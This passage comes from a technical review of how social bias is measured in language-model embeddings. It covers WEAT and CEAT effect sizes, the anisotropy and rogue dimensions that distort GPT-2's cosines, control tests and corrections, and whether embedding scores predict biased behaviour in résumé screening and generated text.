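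The test would also need a baseline, such as a broad set of other names, to show whether each group's lean towards pleasant or unpleasant words is unusual. If first names in general lie closer to pleasant words, both groups will lean that way whatever the model associates with each group in particular. This may explain part of the result for young and old people's names. Level 1 removes any such shared tendency by subtracting one group from the other, but Level 2 does not.

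## Checking that cosine similarity carries meaning in the model

All the scores so far, including the separate leans of each group, assume that a higher cosine means a closer association. This assumption fails in some models, but the test still returns a score and a tiny p-value. Before testing any social groups, a researcher should therefore use the same model, layer and kind of sentences to run a test with a known answer, such as whether flowers lie closer to pleasant words than insects do.

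Guo and Caliskan ran two such controls, one with random sentences and one with the same sentences for all models. The table lists their scores in that order.

| Model | Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | Instruments / weapons, pleasant / unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 1.40 / 1.35 | 1.56 / 1.59 |
| BERT | 0.97 / 0.64 | 0.94 / 0.54 |
| GPT | 1.04 / 1.01 | 1.12 / 1.09 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 / 0.21 | −0.27 / −0.21 |

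GPT-2 barely links flowers with pleasantness, and in its embeddings weapons are closer than musical instruments to the pleasant words. All four of its p-values are below 10⁻³⁰, so significance tests don't reveal the problem. GPT passes both controls, so its small scores on the social tests are better evidence of weak average associations than GPT-2's are. BLOOM scored only 0.08 on flowers and insects in Husse and Spitz's replication, so its score of zero on career and family is not evidence of low bias.

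### How a few dimensions can dominate the cosine

Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's vectors to point in nearly the same direction. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it as the average cosine between randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the top layer. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, explain that a cosine of 0.9 normally suggests that two words are very similar, but if random words average 0.95, the two words are less similar than the average random pair.

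A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension (each number in the vector). Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this to calculate how much each dimension contributes. In GPT-2's top layer, one of the 768 dimensions contributes 76% of the average cosine, and three contribute 97%. They call these "rogue dimensions". In GloVe, no dimension contributes more than about 11%.

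A high average cosine does not by itself ruin an association test. Suppose only the first two numbers in a vector carry meaning, with "rose" at (1, 0), "pleasant" at (1, 0) and "unpleasant" at (0, 1). The cosines of "rose" with "pleasant" and "unpleasant" are 1 and 0. Adding a third number, 10, to every vector changes them to 1 and 0.99. The difference shrinks about a hundredfold, but it shrinks by the same factor for every word, so d stays the same.

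Cosine similarity becomes misleading when the third number varies for reasons unrelated to pleasantness. If it is 15 for "rose" and "unpleasant" but 5 for "pleasant", the cosine of "rose" is 0.991 with "pleasant" and 0.996 with "unpleasant". "Rose" now looks closer to "unpleasant", even though the first two numbers haven't changed.

To see whether this happens in real models, Timkey and van Schijndel compared the cosines of 500,000 random pairs of tokens before and after removing the dimensions that contribute most. The table shows the average cosine in several layers and the share of the variation in cosines that the remaining dimensions can explain once the top three are removed.

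| Layer | GPT-2, average cosine | GPT-2, variation accounted for | BERT, average cosine | BERT, variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.48 | 99.6% | 0.07 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 77.5% | 0.28 | 44.9% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 79.7% | 0.33 | 39.8% |
| 11 | 0.64 | 35.2% | 0.51 | 4.8% |
| 12 (top) | 0.89 | 23.2% | 0.37 | 21.4% |

In the top layer of both models, three of the 768 dimensions mostly determine which pairs of words count as similar. The share of variation accounted for in that layer is almost the same in both models, yet BERT passes the control tests and GPT-2 fails them. An association test averages over many words, so variation unrelated to the word sets may partly cancel out. Measuring the geometry can help explain why a model fails a control test, but it can't replace running the test.

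The dominant dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to a word's position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens that come first in their texts have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. If something similar happens in the top layer, which CEAT uses, "Latisha" at the start of a comment could score very differently from "Latisha" in the middle. Such position effects could explain some of GPT-2's unusually wide spread of scores.

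Timkey and van Schijndel also set each dimension to zero and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2, removing the dimensions that dominate the cosine made very little difference. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, found that GPT-2's dominant directions hold information about sentence structure that helps predict the next word. The two papers disagree about how much the model relies on these directions, but neither finds that they hold much of a word's meaning.

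### Is GPT-2 the least biased of the four models?

Guo and Caliskan conclude that GPT-2 is the least biased model, followed by GPT, BERT and ELMo, and that more contextual models carry less overall bias. Neither the number of parameters nor the amount of training text explains this order, so they turn to Ethayarajh's measure of self-similarity:

self-similarity = average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences − average cosine between random words

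A word's self-similarity is high if its vector never changes and 0 if its vectors are no more alike than those of random words. Ethayarajh found the highest values in ELMo, lower ones in BERT and the lowest in GPT-2, whose top layer came close to 0. Guo and Caliskan suggest that such vectors almost overfit to their contexts. A name's vector would then reflect each sentence it appears in, leaving little general stereotype to find across thousands of sentences.

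The evidence for this explanation is weak. Ethayarajh did not test GPT, so the match covers only three models, and two rankings of three models agree by chance one time in six. The self-similarity scores also depend on the same dominant dimensions. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis without the top five dimensions, GPT-2's words had high self-similarity in every layer. The average cosine between random words was at most 0.25 in every layer of the four models they tested.

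Alternatively, GPT-2 may contain the associations, but cosine similarity in its top layer fails to detect them. Wolfe and colleagues' multilevel test, which reports the raw cosines as well as d, provides evidence for this. They compared GPT-2 base, the smallest version and the one Guo and Caliskan used, with GPT-2 XL, which is about twelve times larger. They put every word into the same template, "This is …".

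| Test | GPT-2 base, d | GPT-2 XL, d |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | 0.42 | 1.65 |
| Instruments / weapons, pleasant / unpleasant | −0.20 | 0.95 |
| White / Black people's names, pleasant / unpleasant | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Men's / women's names, career / family | 0.08 | 1.17 |
| Mathematics / arts, male / female terms | −0.17 | 0.19 |
| Mental / physical disease, temporary / permanent | −1.20 | 1.52 |
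| Young / old people's names, pleasant / unpleasant | −0.44 | 1.27 |

In GPT-2 base, the mean cosine between a set of target words and a set of attribute words is between 0.97 and 0.99 in all ten tests, regardless of which words are compared. In GPT-2 XL, the means range from 0.18 to 0.49, and eight of the ten tests give significant scores in the expected direction.

### What would separate the two explanations

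The failed controls alone can't settle the dispute. If GPT-2's vectors encode so much of each sentence that general associations weaken, the association between flowers and pleasantness should weaken too.

The template results are harder to reconcile with Guo and Caliskan's explanation. The template puts every word in the same sentence, so there are no varied contexts to average over, yet GPT-2 base still fails both controls. Guo and Caliskan could reply that the template itself dominates the vectors. The recovery in GPT-2 XL doesn't settle the question either, because a larger model may have learned stronger associations.

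Correcting the vectors of a single model is a cleaner test, since the model and its sentences stay the same. When Wolfe and Caliskan removed the dominant directions from the vectors of the 12-layer GPT-2, eight of the ten original WEAT tests moved towards the human stereotype. *RPAM* (2026), which calculates associations from a model's probabilities instead of its cosines, also finds information about pleasantness in GPT-2. Its scores for individual words have a rank correlation of 0.67 to 0.79 with human ratings, depending on the template and the number of terms.

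This evidence suggests that GPT-2's low scores come from a failure of measurement. It doesn't show how biased GPT-2 is compared with the other models, because their scores could also change after the same correction. The direct test would be to run CEAT on the same Reddit comments with the original and corrected vectors for all four models. If GPT-2's score for flowers and insects rose to about 1 while its social scores stayed near zero, that would support Guo and Caliskan's ranking. If the social scores rose too, the measure would explain GPT-2's low scores. Until then, it is safer to treat GPT-2's published scores as uninformative than as evidence of low bias.

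### How tiny differences become large effects

A model can pass the control and still produce a large d from very small differences in cosine. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) show this in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* with one word in each set. There is then no scatter inside the groups, so d is always at its limit of 2 or −2, even if the difference between the two associations is negligible.

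In one of their examples, "dog" and "cat" differ by only 0.001 in their association with "womanly" and "manly", but the effect size d is 2. They also reversed a result by changing the attribute words. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" with the pair "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female with "man" and "woman".

They report these results as highly significant, with p-values of zero. But two words can be split in only two ways, so the more cautious rule, which counts ties, gives a p-value of 0.5. This extreme case mainly shows the risk of using very short lists.

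Even with longer lists, a small gap between the two groups' mean associations can give a large d. The next table compares d with this gap, its unstandardised numerator, calculated from the mean cosines that Wolfe and colleagues published.

| Test | GloVe, d | GloVe, gap | GPT-2 XL, d | GPT-2 XL, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | 1.50 | 0.09 | 1.65 | 0.03 |
| White / Black people's names | 1.40 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
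| Men's / women's names, career / family | 1.81 | 0.16 | 1.17 | 0.01 |
| Mental / physical disease | 1.38 | 0.09 | 1.52 | 0.06 |

In GPT-2 XL, a gap of about 0.01 is enough to produce a d of 1.17. The published cosines have only two decimal places, so each gap could be off by as much as 0.02, which is too imprecise to measure the smaller gaps.

Anisotropy pushes all the cosines in a model close together, so a small gap in cosine similarity doesn't prove that an association is weak. Researchers can judge the gap's size against the gap for flowers and insects in the same model and layer. In GloVe, the career and family gap is nearly twice as large as the flower and insect gap. Reporting both gaps to four decimal places lets readers make the same comparison in a contextual model, which they couldn't do from d alone.

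Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that cosines in GloVe and similar static embeddings depend on how common the attribute words are. Vectors of common words tend to be longer, and the cosine divides by length. An unbiased word can therefore have a higher cosine with one attribute word than with another just because those words differ in frequency. The proof does not cover contextual embeddings, but matching the attribute words by frequency is a simple precaution.

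### Changing the layer or correcting the vectors

If a model fails the control, a researcher can take the vectors from another layer or correct for the dominant dimensions. Wolfe and Caliskan's Valence-Assessing Semantics Test (VAST) gives a more detailed check of whether this has worked. Valence is psychologists' term for how pleasant or unpleasant something is. The test has four steps:

1. Take a list of words that people have rated for pleasantness. The lists range from 399 to 13,915 words.
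2. Put each word into a sentence and extract its vector from every layer.
3. Score the word by its mean cosine with 25 pleasant words minus its mean cosine with 25 unpleasant words, divided by the standard deviation of all these cosines.
4. Calculate the correlation between the scores and the human ratings in each layer.

With the template "This is …", the correlation in the top layer of GPT-2 was only 0.32. Subtracting the average vector and removing the dominant directions raised it to 0.76. In layer 8, the correlation reached 0.87 after removing two directions, close to the best result for static embeddings, 0.88.

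The choice of layer also determines how much the surrounding sentence affects the score. Wolfe and Caliskan put pleasant words into unpleasant sentences and unpleasant words into pleasant ones. This hardly affected the correlation in layer 8, but in layer 11 the correlation fell to 0.55, compared with 0.76 for the neutral template. A CEAT in layer 8 would therefore reflect the names more and the comments less, and its effect sizes would probably vary less between draws.

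The correlation was much lower for words that the tokenizer splits into pieces. It peaked at 0.46, in layer 8, while whole words already reached 0.70 in the input layer. This matters for intersectional tests because tokenizers split Black women's names far more often than white men's. A model could pass the control on whole words and still represent many of the names in I1 poorly, so researchers should check split words separately.

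Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections against human judgements of word similarity. They used 4,577 word pairs and averaged each word's vector over 200 to 500 sentences.

| Correction | Result |
|---|---|
| Standardise each dimension (subtract its mean, divide by its standard deviation) | Best overall, with gains everywhere except BERT's early layers |
| Subtract the mean vector and remove the top seven principal components | Usually helped, but the top layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa remained poor |
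| Subtract the mean vector only | Helped in most cases, but not in the top layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Replace each vector's numbers with their ranks | Helped in every layer of every model, often by less |

They could not significantly improve GPT-2's top layer, no matter how many components they removed. Wolfe and Caliskan used much the same method and more than doubled the layer's correlation with pleasantness. The two studies used different sentences and human ratings, so a correction that works for one purpose may not work for another.

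To standardise the vectors for CEAT, the researcher computes each dimension's mean and standard deviation over a broad sample of tokens, applies them to all the stored vectors, and reruns the draws. The researcher should choose the layer and correction from the control tests alone, because trying 13 layers and four corrections on a social test gives 52 scores to choose from.

### Measuring along a valence direction

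Another remedy is to replace cosine similarity. Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, trained a classifier to find the boundary that separates pleasant from unpleasant words by the widest margin. The direction perpendicular to this boundary runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and a vector's position along that direction is the vector's valence score. Because the classifier learns from labelled words, it can give little weight to a dimension with large values that does not help separate them.

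In the top layer of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, these scores correlated with human ratings at 0.81, compared with 0.56 for cosine similarity. The new method also did better in the upper layers of the other four models tested.

To measure bias, Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues generated sentences that describe someone by several social categories at once and end with the word "person". They then compared the valence of "person" in sentences that differ by a single word. This method avoids first names, which can be rare or split into several tokens. The effect size d, averaged across the five models, was 0.60 for "cisgender" against "transgender", 0.48 for "affluent" against "destitute" and 0.42 for "heterosexual" against "homosexual". The class result partly reflects the words themselves, since "destitute" describes a bad situation.

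They also ranked all the sentences by valence without choosing a pair of groups. In GPT-Neo, more than 99% of the most unpleasant tenth of sentences contained "homosexual" and more than 93% contained "transgender". These figures describe each category averaged over the others, so they can't be used to detect interactions. But valence scores from one model and layer share the same units, so a researcher could average them for white men, white women, Black men and Black women and calculate the interaction directly, without the distortion from subtracting separately standardised effect sizes.

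*Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) also measures valence by projection. One of its scores measures how much valence varies across all the intersectional contexts, and the other is a standardised difference between two sets of contexts. The second has the same limitation as d, so it should also be reported with the raw difference.

Finding a direction that tracks pleasantness does not guarantee that the model has one for other ideas. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) compared projections with human ratings of 44,728 words. The best correlation was 0.71 for valence (pleasantness) but only 0.23 for arousal (how exciting or calming a word is). Several of the attribute words in I1, such as "loud" and "aggressive", differ from their opposites in arousal as well as pleasantness. A test that uses them needs its own control, such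 as checking whether "riot" and "siren" lie closer to "loud" than "nap" and "library" do.

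## Comparing embedding scores with what models do

An association score describes only a model's vectors, even when the model passes its control tests. Orgad and Belinkov illustrate this limit with a hypothetical résumé filter. The harm is clear if the filter picks qualified men more often than equally qualified women, but the consequences are unclear if men's names merely lie closer to career words in the filter's vectors. Researchers call measures of the vectors intrinsic and measures of a system's performance or output extrinsic.

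### Do biased vectors go with biased behaviour?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the link with static embeddings. They made the embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the mix of stereotyped sentences in the training text or by moving the vectors afterwards. For each version, they computed WEAT and measured the performance gap between groups in a system that used the vectors. One system did coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and the others detected hate speech in English or Spanish.

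Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between embedding scores and model behavior held for every task and language. In coreference, there was a moderate positive correlation for word2vec embeddings and none for fastText embeddings. In English hate speech detection, moving the vectors produced a positive correlation with one measure of the performance gap, while changing the training text produced a negative one.

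Part of the problem was that WEAT and the tests of model behavior used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) took its WEAT words from the coreference and hate speech tests. With these words, the correlations were moderate to high for coreference, but there was little or no correlation for hate speech. Even with a WEAT score of zero, the coreference system had a performance gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

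Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) tested CEAT on 19 models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. This study is separate from the trait-based one by Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues. For each model, they computed a CEAT score for each group, such as Asian, white and Black people, and used the variance of these scores as the measure of bias. They also calculated the variance in the model's behaviour towards the groups, then correlated the two variances across models. In each cell below, the first correlation uses CEAT's original attribute words, and the second uses 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words.

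| Behaviour compared with CEAT | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in toxicity detection | −0.12 / 0.04 | −0.06 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.42 |
| False alarms in hate speech detection | −0.12 / 0.17 | −0.05 / 0.49 | 0.23 / 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 / 0.91 | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 / −0.46 | 0.67 / −0.18 | −0.42 / 0.38 |

With the original words, most correlations between embedding scores and model behaviour are weak. Matching the words to the behaviour raises the average of the nine toxicity correlations from 0.11 to 0.39, so some of the weakness comes from comparing pleasantness with toxicity. The individual correlations are very imprecise because only 12 of the models were suitable for generating text. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.21 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.41 to 0.70.

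Five of those 12 models are versions of GPT-2, and the smallest of these fails the flower and insect control. A comparison limited to models that pass the control would be a fairer test of CEAT. Cao and colleagues also use the variance between groups, not between sentences. Each group has a single score in the comparison, so the study doesn't test whether the spread of CEAT's effect sizes predicts anything about behaviour.

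### Why the two can differ

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* against expecting a close link between association bias and empirical fairness. Association bias concerns how a model represents the words for a group, while empirical fairness, as they define it, concerns how well the model works for users from that group.

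In their thought experiment, four groups of people come from the north, south, east and west. Southerners use "northern" as a negative word, but northerners never use it. A model that judges the sentiment of text will learn to associate "northern" with negativity. Removing this association makes the model worse at understanding southerners and changes nothing for northerners. Removing negative associations from the words for a group helps users from that group only if they use those words more often than other people do, or differently.

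Cabello and colleagues also compared three association measures with fairness in 13 models, including BERT and RoBERTa. They measured fairness as the gap between how often a model's top guess for a missing word matched men's answers and how often it matched women's. They report only the sign of each correlation, but the values can be calculated from their tables. The correlation with the fairness gap is −0.05 for Tan and Celis's version of WEAT and 0.19 for another version. With only 13 models, the confidence interval around −0.05 runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a very strong link is unlikely, but the data can't establish that the two are independent.

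Newer models can also make an association without using it in a decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models on Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite and others common. In one task, the models divided 100 points among schools or universities of different status, given only a surname. In the other, they scored applicant profiles that differed only in the name, for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid.

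Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones. The difference was 62 points in Gemini 3.6 Flash, yet the surname had almost no effect on that model's decisions. The effect on decisions was also within 0.1 standard deviations of zero in four other models. Across all eight, the correlation between association and decision effects was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Because the decision effects were nearly all close to zero, there was little variation for the association scores to predict. The study is therefore better evidence that a strong association need not affect a decision than that associations and decisions are generally unrelated.

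Defenders of embedding tests usually argue that the tests serve a different purpose from predicting model behaviour. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to measure a model's bias, but still consider it a good descriptive tool for social science and for studying bias in human texts. A researcher studying the stereotypes in a body of text can use WEAT even if its scores don't predict a hate speech detector's errors.

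This defence works only if the descriptive measure is reliable. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), a survey of bias measures, found that many intrinsic measures are incompatible when the templates or types of embedding change. It recommends combining several measures, including some that don't use embeddings, and testing the downstream task. A developer deciding whether to release a hiring tool can find out how it treats applicants only by testing the tool.

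### Replacing cosines with probabilities

The Relative Probability Association Metric is a recent attempt to close the gap between the two kinds of measure. *RPAM* replaces the cosine between two words with the probability that a model continues a prompt with one of them. The prompt for a single target word is "These words are associated: [target] and", and the calculation has three steps:

1. Take the model's raw prediction score for each attribute word as the next word.
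2. Convert these scores into probabilities that sum to 1 over the attribute words alone.
3. Use the probabilities in place of cosines in the WEAT formulas.

Suppose the raw scores after a man's name are 2 for "math", 1 for "algebra", 1 for "poetry" and 0 for "art". Raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The mean is 0.37 for the mathematics words and 0.13 for the arts words. The name's association with mathematics is the difference between the unrounded means, about 0.23.

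The second step removes differences in how likely any of the attribute words are to follow a given prompt. For this prompt in GPT-2, the metric's pleasantness scores correlate with human ratings at 0.79 with the normalisation and −0.37 without it.

The metric gives a positive effect size on all ten original WEAT tests in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct (trained to follow instructions). This includes the tests that GPT-2 fails with cosines. But the researchers developed the prompts on GPT-2 using the WEAT words and human ratings of pleasantness and word similarity, so the GPT-2 results partly reflect that tuning. All ten tests are also expected to give positive effect sizes. Adding pairs of groups with no known difference would show whether the metric gives scores near zero when it should.

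To compare the metric with behaviour, the researchers asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to rate how pleasant 399 words are on a five-point scale. The metric's scores correlated with the model's ratings at 0.73. Human ratings of the same words correlated with them at 0.89, so an existing list of human ratings would predict the model's answers more accurately than the metric does.

Unlike the correlations across models, the 0.73 shows only that words with higher scores tend to get higher ratings within one model. Showing that a model with a larger bias score treats people less equally would require data on social groups from many models. The words in this experiment are mostly non-social, and none of the ten WEAT tests is intersectional, although the metric accepts phrases as targets and so could compare "Black woman" with the other three combinations of race and gender. For each WEAT test, *RPAM*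 reports a single effect size from a fixed prompt, without a distribution over contexts.

### When the cosine makes the decision

In some systems, the vectors directly determine the decision. For example, a search tool can turn a job description and each résumé into vectors, then rank the résumés by their cosine similarity to the job description. If changing the name on a résumé lowers its similarity enough, the applicant drops off the shortlist.

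In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) simulated résumé screening with three text-embedding models built on Mistral-7B. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. At the top of each résumé, they put a first name typical of Black women, Black men, white women or white men, followed by the surname Williams. The main experiments used 20 first names per group.

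For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés with the highest cosines, then used a chi-square test to check whether the groups appeared equally often. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison. The table shows the results from a later summary by Wilson and Caliskan (2025), *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. The last two figures in the first column were calculated by subtraction.

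| Groups compared | Tests favouring the first group | No significant difference | Tests favouring the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White / Black people's names | 85.1% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| Men's / women's names | 51.9% | 37% | 11.1% |
| White men's / Black men's names | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women's / Black men's names | 66.7% | 18.5% | 14.8% |

These are percentages of tests, not of applicants. White men's names were favored over Black men's names in every test, but this doesn't show how many more of their résumés reached the shortlist. Also, 6.3% and 8.6% of 27 tests are not whole numbers, and the summary doesn't explain why.

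Black men are at the greatest disadvantage, not Black women. The advantage of women's names over men's among Black people's names is much larger than the gender gap in either direction among white people's names. This is evidence that race and gender interact, although the size of the interaction depends on the selection rates, not on the number of significant tests. The summary covers only pairs that share a race or a gender, so it includes no direct comparison between white men and Black women, the two groups in Guo and Caliskan's test I1.

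The overall gender result favours men in more than half the tests, which seems to conflict with these findings. This may be because the overall test draws its shortlist from all four groups. If few résumés with Black people's names reach the top 10%, even a small advantage for white men over white women could outweigh the large advantage of Black women over Black men.

The choice of names also affects the race result. To imitate the American population, Wilson and Caliskan's main experiments used white people's names about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. They found that matching the frequencies differently can change which race is favored in most of the tests. Shortening the résumés also increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%, probably because the name then makes up more of the document.

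Résumés from the same occupation as the job description had cosines 0.0437 higher on average than résumés from other occupations. This comparison is a simple check that the cosine has some meaning, like the flower and insect test. A hiring audit could also compare the effect of changing a name with this difference to show how much a name matters relative to relevant experience.

Every résumé and job description provides a different context, so the data contain a distribution of name effects. The published percentages summarise this distribution only as wins and losses by model and occupation. Reporting the difference in selection rates for each job description would show whether a group faces a small disadvantage everywhere or a large one for certain jobs.

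Audits of generative models find different results, but those models read résumés and write an answer instead of ranking them by cosine similarity. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 of them as résumé screeners. Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white people's and men's names, with a gender gap of 1.92 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points. *Fairness Is Not Enough* also included résumés with no name, and found that one Gemini model rated an underqualified résumé lower when it had a man's or a woman's name than when it had none, which a comparison of only men with women would miss.

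*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models by having each play a job seeker and rate its interest in an advertisement from 1 to 10. When the wording was subtly exclusionary, the average rating was 6.80 for Black women and 6.78 for Black men, the lowest of any racial group. The paper found no evidence of an interaction between race and gender with either exclusionary wording (p = 0.21) or inclusive wording (p = 0.62). None of these results shows how a current embedding model would rank applicants, so a company that uses one needs to audit the model's rankings directly.

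### Measuring variation in generated answers

Many leading models are closed, so researchers can read their answers but not their internal vectors. Researchers can still put the same groups into many contexts and measure how much the answers change.

*Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective* (Yanaka, He and colleagues, 2025) tests large language models with inter-JBBQ, a set of Japanese questions about renting, marriage, research careers and social etiquette. Each question describes two people who differ in one attribute and may share others, such as nationality and income. In one example, a man and a woman attend a matchmaking event where one pays 5,000 yen and the other pays 20,000. The model must say who paid more, and the right answer is "unknown" unless the text adds a clue.

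They tested GPT-4o and four versions of Swallow, an open Japanese model. The largest Swallow model trained to follow instructions correctly answered 85.3% of the questions that contained no clue. Its accuracy on these questions varied widely by topic: 99.0% for etiquette, 92.6% for renting, 90.3% for research and only 59.2% for marriage.

GPT-4o answered 99.9% of these questions correctly, but only 57.9% of those with a clue, and 22.1% on etiquette. It probably chose "unknown" too often, so its 99.9% score isn't enough to show that it is unbiased.

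Yanaka and colleagues conclude that the same combination of attributes can produce different biases in different contexts. Their main example doesn't isolate this effect, because the groups being compared also change: the marriage questions compare women with transgender people, while the research questions compare women with men. Single answers can also be unstable. In the research questions, the larger Swallow model without instruction training chose the woman when given only gender, the man when both people were American, and the woman again when both also had the same income. The researchers note that they have too few questions per combination for statistical analysis. They report accuracy by topic and individual answers, but no distribution of bias for a given combination.

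Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring a distribution in *Invisible Influences*. They asked five models the same five questions about work and education, with and without instructions to answer as one of six personas, such as a Black woman with a disability in corporate America or a young male gamer. They scored the answers with three association tests, including CEAT, and calculated how much each persona changed the average score.

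The scores came from the vectors of other models, such as BERT, so they describe the generated text and not the vectors of the model that wrote it. The method therefore works with closed models, but bias in the scoring model can affect the result.

For the Black woman with a disability, the average change was −0.135 in GPT-4o and −0.158 in DeepSeek-R1. The changes varied more across the five questions in DeepSeek-R1 (−0.337 to −0.006) than in GPT-4o (−0.238 to −0.086). The paper reports a standard deviation for each persona, and for this one it is 0.053 in GPT-4o and 0.109 in DeepSeek-R1. The paper defines this as variation between repeated answers to the same question, but these two figures match the variation between the five questions.

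The direction of the changes is harder to interpret because the paper calls positive baseline scores stereotypical in one place and anti-stereotypical in another. The personas also differ in several attributes at once, so the study can't separate the effects of race and gender.

Some variation between questions comes from chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the scores of repeated answers had a standard deviation of 0.06, and each published score averaged five answers. The difference between the scores with and without a persona would then vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.038. Subtracting the square of 0.038 from the square of GPT-4o's 0.053 and taking the square root would leave 0.037 for real differences between questions. This calculation requires several answers to every prompt.

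Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Prejudice and Volatility*, make the spread part of the measure itself. Their framework divides a model's risk of discrimination into prejudice, which persists across contexts, and volatility, which comes from inconsistency between them. A simple calculation illustrates the idea. If b is the bias in one context, then:

mean of b² = (mean of b)² + variance of b

The first term on the right measures the average bias, and the second measures its variation. For GPT-2 on test I1, the mean of about 0.05 and the recovered standard deviation of about 0.9 give 0.0025 + 0.81, so variation accounts for more than 99% of the total. The calculation doesn't separate real differences between contexts from noise, which matters for GPT-2 because its cosines are unreliable.

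To study an intersectional bias in a closed model, a researcher can put all four combinations of race and gender into each context, ask every question several times, and use the interaction between race and gender in that context as b.
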